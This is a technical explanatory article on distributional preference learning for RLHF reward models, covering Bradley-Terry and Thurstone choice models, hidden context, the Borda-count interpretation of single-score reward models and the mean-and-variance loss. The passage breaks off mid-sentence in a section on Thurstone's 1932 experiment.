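# Distributional preference learning: estimating the spread of utilities from pairwise comparisons

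## Pairwise comparisons, utilities and hidden context

Distributional preference learning (DPL) is a way of training reward models, which learn from human choices to score an AI system's responses. A standard reward model gives each response a single number, while a DPL model gives it a distribution over numbers, which can distinguish a reply everyone finds mildly useful from one that some people badly need and the rest would rather skip. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, of the University of California, Berkeley and MIT, introduced the method in December 2023 in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A workshop poster at the NeurIPS conference that month presented the same results under an earlier title, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*. The researchers aimed to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward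 model's input.

### From choices to scores

Reward models are one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chat assistants since OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the usual sequence, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers. Then they show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. Picking the better answer takes less effort than writing an ideal one. It also avoids a problem with marks out of ten, since one person's 3 may not be another person's 3, as *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) points out. A typical item from the public dataset PRISM asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and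 the annotator preferred that answer.

The record of such a comparison holds a winner and a loser but no score. To get scores out of it, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on utility, a number for how good a response is to a given person or by a given standard. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Write $a$ and $b$ for two responses, each taken together with its prompt, and $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ for their utilities. Then the chance that an annotator prefers $a$ is

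$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a utility gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the probabilities. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The model also carries Luce's name because he derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959.

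The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have swapped for one that produces a single number, $\hat u(a)$. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood over $n$ comparisons, with $a_i$ the winner and $b_i$ the loser of comparison $i$:

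$$L(\hat u) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat u(a_i) - \hat u(b_i)\big).$$

Suppose the model currently scores $a$ one unit above $b$. An annotator who picks $a$ adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the sum, and one who picks $b$ adds about 1.31. If 73 annotators in 100 pick $a$, the average loss is 0.58. It would be 0.69 if the model scored the two responses equally, and 0.67 if the gap were 2. The loss is lowest at the gap that reproduces the observed split. With only two responses, the fitted gap is therefore just the vote share converted to another scale, and it adds no information about how much the annotators cared.

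A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization, then uses those scores to train the assistant. It raises the probability of responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the fine-tuned model it started as. Developers can also leave the assistant unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, errors in the scores affect the responses people read.

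### Thurstone's noisy draws

Under the BTL formula, 27 people in 100 pick the response with the lower utility, but the formula doesn't explain why. DPL descends from an older account that does, which the Chicago psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone gave in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Thurstone considered people who compare handwriting specimens, weights or shades of grey. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the person's inner reaction to a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and he called the standard deviation of that fluctuation the discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous specimen.

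In modern terms, each judgement draws a noisy utility for each item and the larger draw wins. If the draws for $a$ and $b$ are normal, with means $\mu_a, \mu_b$, standard deviations $\sigma_a, \sigma_b$ and correlation $\rho$, their difference is normal too. Its variance is

$$s^2 = \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b + \sigma_b^2,$$

and the chance that $a$ wins is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\big((\mu_a - \mu_b)/s\big),$$

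where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The dispersions do real work here. Take uncorrelated draws and a gap of 1 between the means. If both items have a standard deviation of 0.5, the better one wins 92% of the time. Raise the standard deviation of the worse item to 2 and the figure falls to 69%, although neither mean has moved.

Thurstone thought the full equation was almost impossibly laborious for building a scale by hand, and he offered a series of simplified cases. Case III sets the correlation to zero and lets each item keep its own dispersion. Case V, which became the popular version, also makes all the dispersions equal. Thurstone considered it good enough for "rather coarse scaling".

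BTL is Case V with a different noise distribution. Replace the normal draws by independent draws from Gumbel distributions that all have the same scale. (The Gumbel is a skewed bell curve. It often turns up as the limiting distribution of the largest of many random quantities, where the normal turns up for their average.) Centre each draw on its item's utility, so that the chance of a draw below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{u(a)-x})$ for $a$ and likewise for $b$. Integrating over the draws for $a$ then gives

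$$P(a \succ b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{u(a)-x}\, \exp\!\big(-(e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)})\,e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

which is the BTL formula. The choice between normal and Gumbel noise matters little in practice, since, as Hamilton and colleagues note, the two fitted models usually come out very similar.

The assumption of equal noise matters more. On this reading, a standard reward model already has a spread around every score, with the same standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.28$ units for every response. Training can change the gaps between scores but cannot give one response a wider spread than another. The normal form of DPL brings back the unequal spreads of Thurstone's Case III and uses a neural network to estimate them.

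Thurstone's law described one observer who judges many times. Extending it to a group whose members each judge once required a further assumption, that the group's perceptions of an item are normally distributed, and he called this safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way". Datasets for reward models pool the choices of many people, and the splits among those people are often of interest. The random utility model from economics is a version of the same mathematics that fits this situation better, and *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes it in passing. Each option has a utility common to everybody plus a private part that varies from person to person, so what Thurstone treated as fluctuation can be somebody's settled and reasonable taste.

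### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues generalise this by giving utility a second argument. The utility of a response becomes $u(a, z)$, where $z$ stands for everything relevant that the reward model cannot see. For each comparison, nature draws $z$ from a population with distribution $\mathcal{D}_z$, and the person picks whichever response has the higher utility given that $z$. A tie counts as half a vote each way. Leaving ties aside, the probability that the data show $a$ beating $b$ is

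$$p(a,b) = P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_z}\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big),$$

the share of the population, by weight, for which $a$ is better. The reward model receives $a$, $b$ and the winner. It never receives $z$.

The motivating example is a hypothetical company that builds an AI assistant to help high school students with college admissions and trains it on customers' judgements of which replies are helpful. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers (say 80%) come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so replies about the grant tend to lose comparisons. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is a slight improvement for most students, but it removes information that the low-income minority rely on to work out how they can afford college.

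Some invented numbers show what went missing. Let a mention of the grant be worth 10 units to a low-income student and cost a high-income student 1 unit of annoyance. The expected utility of the mention, its utility averaged over the hidden context, is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so on average students gain from it. The votes nonetheless run four to one against, and a BTL model fitted to this single pair puts the mention $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ units below its alternative. If the grant were worth 100 units to the students who need it, every vote would be the same and so would the fitted score. (With more than two responses, a single-score model ranks them by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response from the set.)

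The definition of $z$ is deliberately broad, and the 2023 paper lists four sources of it. People may know things about their circumstances that are missing from the model's input. In the paper's small example, an annotator's preferences depend on the day of the week, but the dataset leaves out the date. Developers may also merge comparisons that they collected under different instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, one part records which response is more helpful and another records which is less harmful. Once the parts are pooled, the reward model's input has no field showing which question the annotator was answering.

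Hidden context can also come from differences between people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long, and adds that judgements shift with culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. The last source of hidden context on the paper's list is noisy or irrational judgement. Here $z$ is a set of random errors, one for each response. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the model reduces exactly to Thurstone's Case V.

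Using one symbol for all of this hides differences that matter. An annotator's tiredness and a student's poverty enter the equation in the same way, but a developer would want to average out the tiredness and would be wrong to average out the poverty. The formalism is good at showing that something is missing from the input, but identifying it requires looking at the data.

### Spread and estimation uncertainty

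DPL aims to measure the spread that comes from disagreement, which is easy to confuse with estimation uncertainty, the doubt that comes from limited data. In the admissions assistant example, if 80 of 100 comparisons go against the grant reply, the standard error on that share is 4 percentage points, and the true figure could well be 76% or 84%. After 10,000 comparisons with the same split, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. With unlimited data, the company would know the 80–20 split exactly, but a fifth of the students would still want the reply that the other four-fifths reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues state explicitly that DPL targets this disagreement and that its distributions need not narrow to a point even with infinite data.

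The usual tools for estimation uncertainty would miss it. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of these tools, identifies ensembles as the most common approach. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points and treat the variance of their scores as the uncertainty. With enough of the admissions data, every model in an ensemble would converge to the same gap of 1.39, so the ensemble would show almost no uncertainty about a reply that divides the population. Young (2026) proves a related general result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, showing that ensemble disagreement can fall to zero while the uncertainty it is supposed to estimate stays positive.

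Statisticians often sort these cases into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *RewardUQ* classifies DPL's mean-and-variance model as aleatoric, but the label fits only partly. By the standard definition, no additional information can reduce aleatoric uncertainty; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip. But if the admissions company recorded each student's family income and gave it to the reward model, most of the spread on the Pell Grant reply would disappear. Young argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of data one is allowed to collect, and distinguishes uncertainty that more samples remove from uncertainty that can be reduced only by gathering data differently. Hidden income seems to be of the second kind, while momentary lapses of judgement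 are closer to the coin flip. Collecting more comparisons reduces estimation uncertainty but not the spread, which shrinks only when the dataset includes a new variable such as income.

### What a DPL model outputs

For each response, a DPL model estimates how $u(a,z)$ is distributed as $z$ varies over the population. The mean-and-variance model outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, while the categorical model outputs probabilities on a fixed grid of utility values. Ideally, the distribution for the Pell Grant reply would have four-fifths of its weight a little below the alternative and one-fifth far above it. A normal distribution could show this only as a large standard deviation, but the categorical model can represent two separate peaks. Both models train on the same comparisons as a standard reward model, with a different output layer and loss. In *Preference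 Learning in Alignment*, a talk that December, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called the change "almost a drop in replacement". He thought its main use was detecting hidden context, since a wide distribution is a reason to go back to the comparisons, look for what the annotators were responding to, and perhaps start recording it.

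## What a single-score model learns when a variable is missing

Before proposing DPL, Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a single score means when the data pool many people or circumstances. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a BTL model ranks responses by Borda count. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, the Borda count of $a$ is

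$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of the population for which $a$ beats $c$, and a response ties with itself, so that $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the equivalent voting rule in eighteenth-century France: each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below. The theorem holds for any kind of hidden context, and it makes every single-score model the winner's list of an election that its developers may not know they held.

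### Matching wins to wins

The proof needs only the condition for a minimum of the training loss. Nudge the score $\hat u(a)$ upwards, and each rival $c$ contributes to the slope of the loss the difference between the predicted chance that $a$ beats $c$ and the actual share of wins. At the minimum these differences sum to zero, so

$$\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,c) = |\mathcal{A}|\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

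In words, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Let $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - \hat u(c))$, which is the same function for every response and increases with $t$. Since $f(\hat u(a)) = |\mathcal{A}|\,\mathrm{BC}(a)$, a response with more wins must have a higher score. If a response won every time, its score would grow without bound, but a small penalty on large scores prevents that. The penalty adds a positive multiple of $t$ to $f$, so $f$ still increases and the scores still rank responses by Borda count.

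The mathematics is older than RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to Zermelo's paper on chess ratings and the link with Borda to a 2009 article on voting. The 2023 paper's contribution was to let $p(a,c)$ be an average over the variables the model does not observe.

The theorem also assumes that every response can take any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it may not reach the ranking the theorem predicts. Halpern and colleagues describe datasets in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but a fitted model whose scores must be a linear function of fixed features ranks them the other way round. Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. The theorem also assumes the usual training loss on raw votes. Some developers instead reduce each pair's votes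 to the majority verdict before training, and the fitted model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority.

### Regression on utilities

Suppose people could report utilities instead of choices, and developers fitted $\hat u$ by least squares. For each response the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat u(a) - u(a,z))^2\big] = \hat u(a)^2 - 2\,\hat u(a)\,\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)] + \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)^2],$$

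which is smallest when $\hat u(a)$ equals the expected utility $\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. A missing variable makes the individual predictions less accurate but leaves the score at the average. In the Pell Grant example, regression would put the mention 1.2 units above its alternative, where the BTL model put it 1.39 units below.

Borda count and expected utility do give the same ranking in one important case, when the part of a response's utility that varies with the hidden context, $\epsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar u(a)$, is independent and identically distributed across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this under a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. When every response has noise of the same shape, a higher average shifts the whole distribution up, so the better of two responses beats any third response at least as often as the worse one does, and it wins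 more than half of their direct comparisons. Normal and uniform noise both qualify. A single-score model still gets the order right if annotators make occasional mistakes equally often on every kind of response.

Hidden needs and tastes rarely behave like that, because their effect depends on what a response says. The Pell Grant reply's utility is 8.8 units above its average for a fifth of the students and 2.2 units below it for the rest, while a reply about application deadlines might be worth about the same to everyone. Independence also tends to fail, because someone who dislikes one long answer probably dislikes the next.

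A small simulation in the 2023 paper shows how far a ranking by Borda count can differ from one by expected utility. The responses are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes the response worth either double its number or nothing, so its expected utility is still its number. Response 1 therefore has the highest expected utility, but its Borda count is 0.55, the same as that of response 0.45, because half the time it is worth nothing and loses to every response below 0.8. A single-score model trained on such comparisons gave scores that followed the Borda count closely and diverged from expected utility starting at 0.8.

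### A majority favourite in second place

In the Pell Grant case most people vote against the response with the higher expected utility, and one might blame the majority for the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed an example with three responses in which majorities get every pair right and the model still gets the order wrong. The utilities depend on a hidden variable with three relevant ranges:

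| Response | 60% of cases | Next 30% | Last 10% | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| $b$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| $c$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Response $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of comparisons and also beats $c$ in 60%. Response $b$ beats $c$ in 90%. Each majority therefore favours the response with the higher expected utility. The Borda counts are

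$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \tfrac{0.5+0.6+0.6}{3} \approx 0.57,\quad \mathrm{BC}(b) = \tfrac{0.4+0.5+0.9}{3} = 0.60,\quad \mathrm{BC}(c) = \tfrac{0.4+0.1+0.5}{3} \approx 0.33,$$

and $b$ comes first, although $a$ beats it head to head and is worth more than twice as much on average. What lifts $b$ is its lopsided record against $c$.

No set of three BTL scores can reproduce these vote shares. With $c$ fixed at 0, maximum likelihood gives scores of about 1.03 for $a$ and 1.17 for $b$. The fitted model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 46% of the time (the true figure is 60%), that $a$ beats $c$ 74% of the time (truly 60%), and that $b$ beats $c$ 76% of the time (truly 90%). The predicted win rates of $a$ against its two rivals still add up to the true total of 1.2, and those of $b$ to the true total of 1.3.

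If developers first reduced the votes to the majority's choice in each pair, $a$ would rank first here, since it beats both alternatives. This would not help the Pell Grant reply, which loses the majority vote.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

There is a second way to write the Borda count, and it shows what the model does to strong preferences. Fix a hidden context $z$ and let $F_z(x)$ be the share of responses whose utility in that context is below $x$, counting ties as half. Then

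$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big].$$

The proof swaps the order of two averages. The Borda count of $a$ is the share of contexts in which $a$ beats a given rival, averaged over rivals. Equivalently, it is the share of rivals that $a$ beats in a given context, averaged over contexts. This second share is the percentile of $a$ among the responses, as judged in that context. Borda count therefore averages percentiles over contexts, while expected utility averages $u(a,z)$ itself.

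With three responses, first place is worth 5/6, second place 1/2 and last place 1/6. Response $a$ comes first in 60% of cases and last in 40%. Response $b$ comes first in 30% and second in the remaining 70%, and it is never last. The seven units by which $a$ leads $b$ in most cases count for one place and no more. They would count for one place if $a$ were worth 1,000 there, or 4. At 4, in fact, the expected utility of $a$ falls to 2.4 and $b$ deserves its first place, though not a single comparison has changed. (No method can recover expected utilities from comparisons alone.)

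When there are many responses and their utilities in a given context follow a bell curve, $F_z$ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A response gains 34 percentile points by moving from average to one standard deviation above average, but only about 2 by moving from two standard deviations above to three. So very good and very bad responses count for less than their utilities warrant.

The conversion to percentiles also happens separately in each context, which may matter more than the S shape. A person who barely cares which answer appears still has a first choice and a last, so Borda count gives them the same range of percentiles, and therefore the same weight, as a person whose college place depends on the answer.

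### Strong preferences and who holds them

Whether that is a fault depends on who holds the strong preferences and why. The Pell Grant case supports calling it a fault. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a harsher example. Nine users in ten slightly prefer one response to another (utility 1 against 0.5), and the tenth finds the first response offensive (−10 against 0.5). The inoffensive response has the higher average utility, 0.5 to −0.1, but the offensive one has the higher Borda count, 0.53 to 0.47.

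*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility can be lost in the worst case. Users in its model have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose by the BTL formula with every utility gap multiplied by $\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means nearly error-free choices. A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can get its distortion below roughly $\beta/2$. At $\beta = 5$ this lower bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about two-fifths of the best average.

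Part of the loss is therefore unavoidable for any method that learns from comparisons. For large $\beta$, though, the distortion of Borda count is at least about $\beta$, twice the floor. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the floor. Instead of learning scores, it searches for a policy whose responses win at least half of their pairwise votes against those of any other policy. When the calculation includes the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$, while Nash learning stays at the floor. These guarantees are for the least favourable population, and an ordinary population may lose much less.

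However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". For example, a partisan reply might raise utility by 100 units for each of a tenth of users and lower it by 5 for each of the rest. Its expected utility is 5.5, so a designer who maximises the average would have to show it to everyone. The reply would lose under Borda count, and many people would prefer that result. Averages are also easy to manipulate when the scale has no upper limit, since anyone can report a bigger number, whereas a comparison gives each person only one vote per pair.

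Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favors broad acceptability over deep support. Its critics find the results bland. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the complaint with three equally common kinds of reader. One wants long summaries (4 units), one wants short ones (4 units), and one mildly prefers medium length (1 unit). A medium summary gives everyone at least 1 unit, while a long or short one gives two of the three groups nothing. Borda count narrowly ranks medium first, but average utility ranks it last, at 1 against 1.33. The criticism seems overstated here, because a developer who can ship only one length might reasonably choose the one that gives every group something. The stronger complaint is that a single-score model makes this choice by default, and treats a student who needs money for college the same as a user who enjoys a partisan jab.

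### Gains from misreporting

If training works like an election, annotators can vote tactically, and Borda count is notorious for rewarding tactical voting. Borda answered this objection by saying that he intended his scheme only for honest men.

In an invented example, sixty of a hundred annotators rank response $x$ first, $y$ second and $w$ last. The other forty rank $y$ first, then $x$, then $w$. Honest labels give Borda counts of 0.70 for $x$, 0.63 for $y$ and 0.17 for $w$, so the model ranks $x$ first. Now the forty start to mark $w$ as better than $x$, which none of them believes, while still labeling every comparison with $y$ honestly. The count for $x$ drops to 0.57, that of $w$ rises to 0.30, and $y$ wins with its 0.63 unchanged. Slightly more than twenty of them would be enough to change the winner.

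One annotator could not have done this alone. A theorem in the textbook chapter *Manipulability and the Borda Count* (Macmillan) states that with exactly three candidates, no single voter can replace the sole Borda winner with another sole winner whom that voter prefers, but with four candidates a single voter sometimes can. In a dataset with thousands of annotators, the realistic worry is a bloc, such as contractors who share a political aim, which would need a fair idea of how everyone else will vote.

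Other ways of combining annotators' preferences are also vulnerable to dishonest labelling. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods other researchers designed for annotators with diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes gain by labelling dishonestly. For one of these methods, the paper gives an example in which a single annotator makes the resulting assistant almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that affects nobody's utility.

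They also proved that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by lying. The proof treats the training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter's preferences or chooses between two fixed candidates. Their compromise estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes a median. Under extra assumptions, this leaves only a small incentive to lie, but it requires a record of who made each comparison, which pooled data often lack. None of these results measures how often annotators misreport.

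### Dependence on the sampled alternatives

A response's Borda count, and therefore its rank, depends on which other responses the developers sampled for comparison, whereas its expected utility does not. If they sampled some responses more often than others, the theorem still holds with a weighted average, and the model ranks responses by their probability of beating a response drawn at random from the distribution used for the comparisons.

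The three-response example shows the effect. Response $b$ ranks first because of its comparisons with $c$. If $c$ makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses, those comparisons no longer outweigh $b$'s direct losses to $a$, and $a$ moves into first place even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Two types of user, A and B, are equally common and choose by the BTL formula:

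| Response | Utility to A | Utility to B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

$y_2$ has the highest average utility. If the developers sample $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and $y_3$ only 2% of the time, Borda count also ranks $y_2$ first. If the share of $y_3$ rises to 4%, Borda count ranks $y_1$ first instead. Type A nearly always picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ and type B nearly always does the reverse, so $y_2$ wins only 50.2% of direct comparisons with $y_1$. Against $y_3$, $y_1$ wins 57% of the time and $y_2$ only 52%, so a few more comparisons with $y_3$ are enough to put $y_1$ ahead. More data will not change this, since the calculation already assumes an infinite amount.

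The same researchers give another example, in which the margin is wide rather than a near-tie. With only $y_1$ and $y_2$, $y_2$ leads. They then add a third response that is worth 2 units to both types and is no one's favourite. When all three are sampled equally often, $y_1$ leads by 0.62 to 0.55. The reversal can also appear in the trained assistant. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment on synthetic preferences in which an RLHF-trained policy with two options almost never chose the one that the majority rejected. After a third option was added, the policy chose the rejected option almost every time.

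Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals are with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer, and varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136. In half of those 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one answer to another was enough to change the ranking. Most rankings held, but survey questions offer a short, fixed list of answers, while a chatbot can give any number of replies.

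Near-duplicates are likely to cause trouble for chatbots because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Each paraphrase counts as another rival. Adding two paraphrases of $a$ to the three-response example shrinks $c$ to a fifth of the set, which is enough to put $a$ first. Adding two paraphrases of $b$ instead would also put $a$ first, even though $a$ is $b$'s competitor. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing response should not change the scores a reward model learns. The standard BTL fit fails this test when the copies are only approximate. A weighted version passes by counting each response in proportion to the region of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other. Developers then have to decide how to measure closeness between two texts, and different measures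 give different weights.

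## The mean-and-variance model

When annotators disagree about which of two replies is better, a single-score model can represent the disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out. The mean-and-variance model also estimates the spread of each reply's utility, which can account for the disagreement while the average utilities stay well apart.

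### From two normal curves to a loss

For each response $a$ the model outputs a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, which together define a normal distribution over the response's utility. To predict a vote between $a$ and $b$, take one independent draw from each distribution and let the larger draw win, as in Thurstone's Case III. The means subtract and the variances add:

$$u_a - u_b \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_a - \mu_b,\; \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2\big).$$

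Response $a$ wins when this difference is positive, so

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ had means of 1 and 0. When both standard deviations were 0.5 ($s \approx 0.71$), $a$ had a 92% chance of winning. Raising $b$'s standard deviation to 2 ($s \approx 2.06$) cut that chance to 69%. Raising $a$'s instead has the same effect, because the formula depends on the variances only through their sum.

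The loss for a comparison that $a$ won is $L = -\log \Phi(z)$, and training minimises the average loss over the dataset. If 69 of 100 annotators pick $a$, the average loss is 0.85 with the narrow spreads and 0.62 with the wide one. If 92 pick $a$, it is 0.28 with the narrow spreads and 0.44 with the wide one.

The model draws the two utilities independently, which is a simplification because the same person judges both replies. A taste that raises or lowers both utilities equally doesn't affect the comparison, so the learned spread does not include this shared variation, though a later variant of the model estimates a correlation between the draws.

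### How one vote moves the spread

Write $\varphi$ for the density of the standard normal. The chain rule gives the slope of the loss for the winner's two parameters:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_a} = -\frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_a} = \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)\,\sigma_a}{s^3}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

Training moves each parameter against its slope. The winner's mean always rises, but the change in its spread depends on the sign of $\mu_a - \mu_b$. If the winner already had the higher mean, the slope for its spread is positive and the spread falls. If the winner had the lower mean, the vote was an upset and the spread rises. If the means were equal, the slope is zero and the spread doesn't change. The loser's spread follows the same formula with $\sigma_b$ in place of $\sigma_a$, so an upset increases both spreads, and the larger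 one changes more.

Upsets are rarer than expected wins, but each one has a larger effect on the estimated spreads. With means 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to each spread is 0.23 when $a$ wins and −2.64 when $b$ wins, nearly twelve times as steep. The two effects cancel when $a$ wins 92% of the votes, which is the rate the model predicts at those settings. If $a$ wins less often than that, the spreads grow.

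An upset also pulls the two means together, so training divides the correction between means and spreads. Ignoring signs, the slope for $\sigma_a$ is $(\mu_a - \mu_b)\,\sigma_a/s^2$ times the slope for $\mu_a$. When the means are close, almost all of the correction goes to the means. A dataset of mostly near-equal pairs therefore gives little information about spread, even if it is large.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different likelihood. It averages the BTL probability $\sigma(u_a - u_b)$ over the two normal distributions, whereas in DPL the larger draw always wins. The integral has no convenient closed form, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. They explain how the spread moves by the shape of the logistic curve, which bends downwards above zero and upwards below it. Averaging over a wider range therefore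 lowers the predicted chance of an expected win and raises that of an upset, so their spreads move in the same directions as DPL's. The logistic step acts roughly like adding a fixed variance of 2.9 to every comparison, which would lower the 92% in the example above to about 71%.

### Results against many rivals

Comparisons of a single pair of responses aren't enough to estimate either response's spread. If the means are 1 and 0 and one response has a wide spread, the first is preferred 69% of the time, but means of 0.34 and 0 with two narrow spreads give the same rate. Thurstone noted in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927) that every judgement contains the fluctuation of at least two items, so the spread of one item has to be measured indirectly.

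The way round this is to look at how a response does against rivals of different quality. Take two rivals with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5:

| Response | Wins against the weaker rival | Wins against the stronger rival |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 69% | 31% |
| Mean 0.34, standard deviation 0.5 | 69% | 1% |

A response with high variance loses to weak responses more often than its mean would suggest, and it also beats strong ones more often. Lowering the mean of a low-variance response reproduces the extra losses but makes wins against strong responses rarer. In the 2023 paper's simulation, the responses whose utility depends on a coin flip are an extreme case. Response 0.9 has a utility of either 1.8 or 0, so it wins half its comparisons with both response 0.1 and response 0.7. A normal distribution can come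 close to these equal win rates only if its variance is very high, and the fitted model did give these responses high variance.

Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), described the same pattern with handwriting specimens. Two specimens have equal average excellence, but judges agree about only one of them. The two split the votes evenly when compared with each other. The one judges agree on wins perhaps 90 or 95% of the votes against a third, inferior specimen, while the ambiguous one wins only 70 or 80%. Thurstone also constructed a case in which two gaps in average excellence produce the same 71% vote, although one gap is 50% larger, because the specimens on either side of the larger gap are more ambiguous.

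Estimating every item's mean and dispersion takes at least four items. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ vote shares, each of which gives one equation. There are $2n-2$ unknowns, because Thurstone had to set one item's mean as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit. Four items give six equations for six unknowns, while three items give only three equations for four unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee precise estimates.

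Thurstone tried the method on real disagreement in 1932. For *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, 250 pupils at a Chicago high school went through all 78 pairs of 13 nationalities and ethnic groups and underlined the one they would rather associate with. Thurstone converted each vote share into its $z$ value. For a given item $i$, these values vary across rivals by an amount $V_i$, their standard deviation. A wide item has a flat record, so its $V_i$ is small. With a linear approximation to the square root, and the average dispersion as the unit, the estimate comes out as

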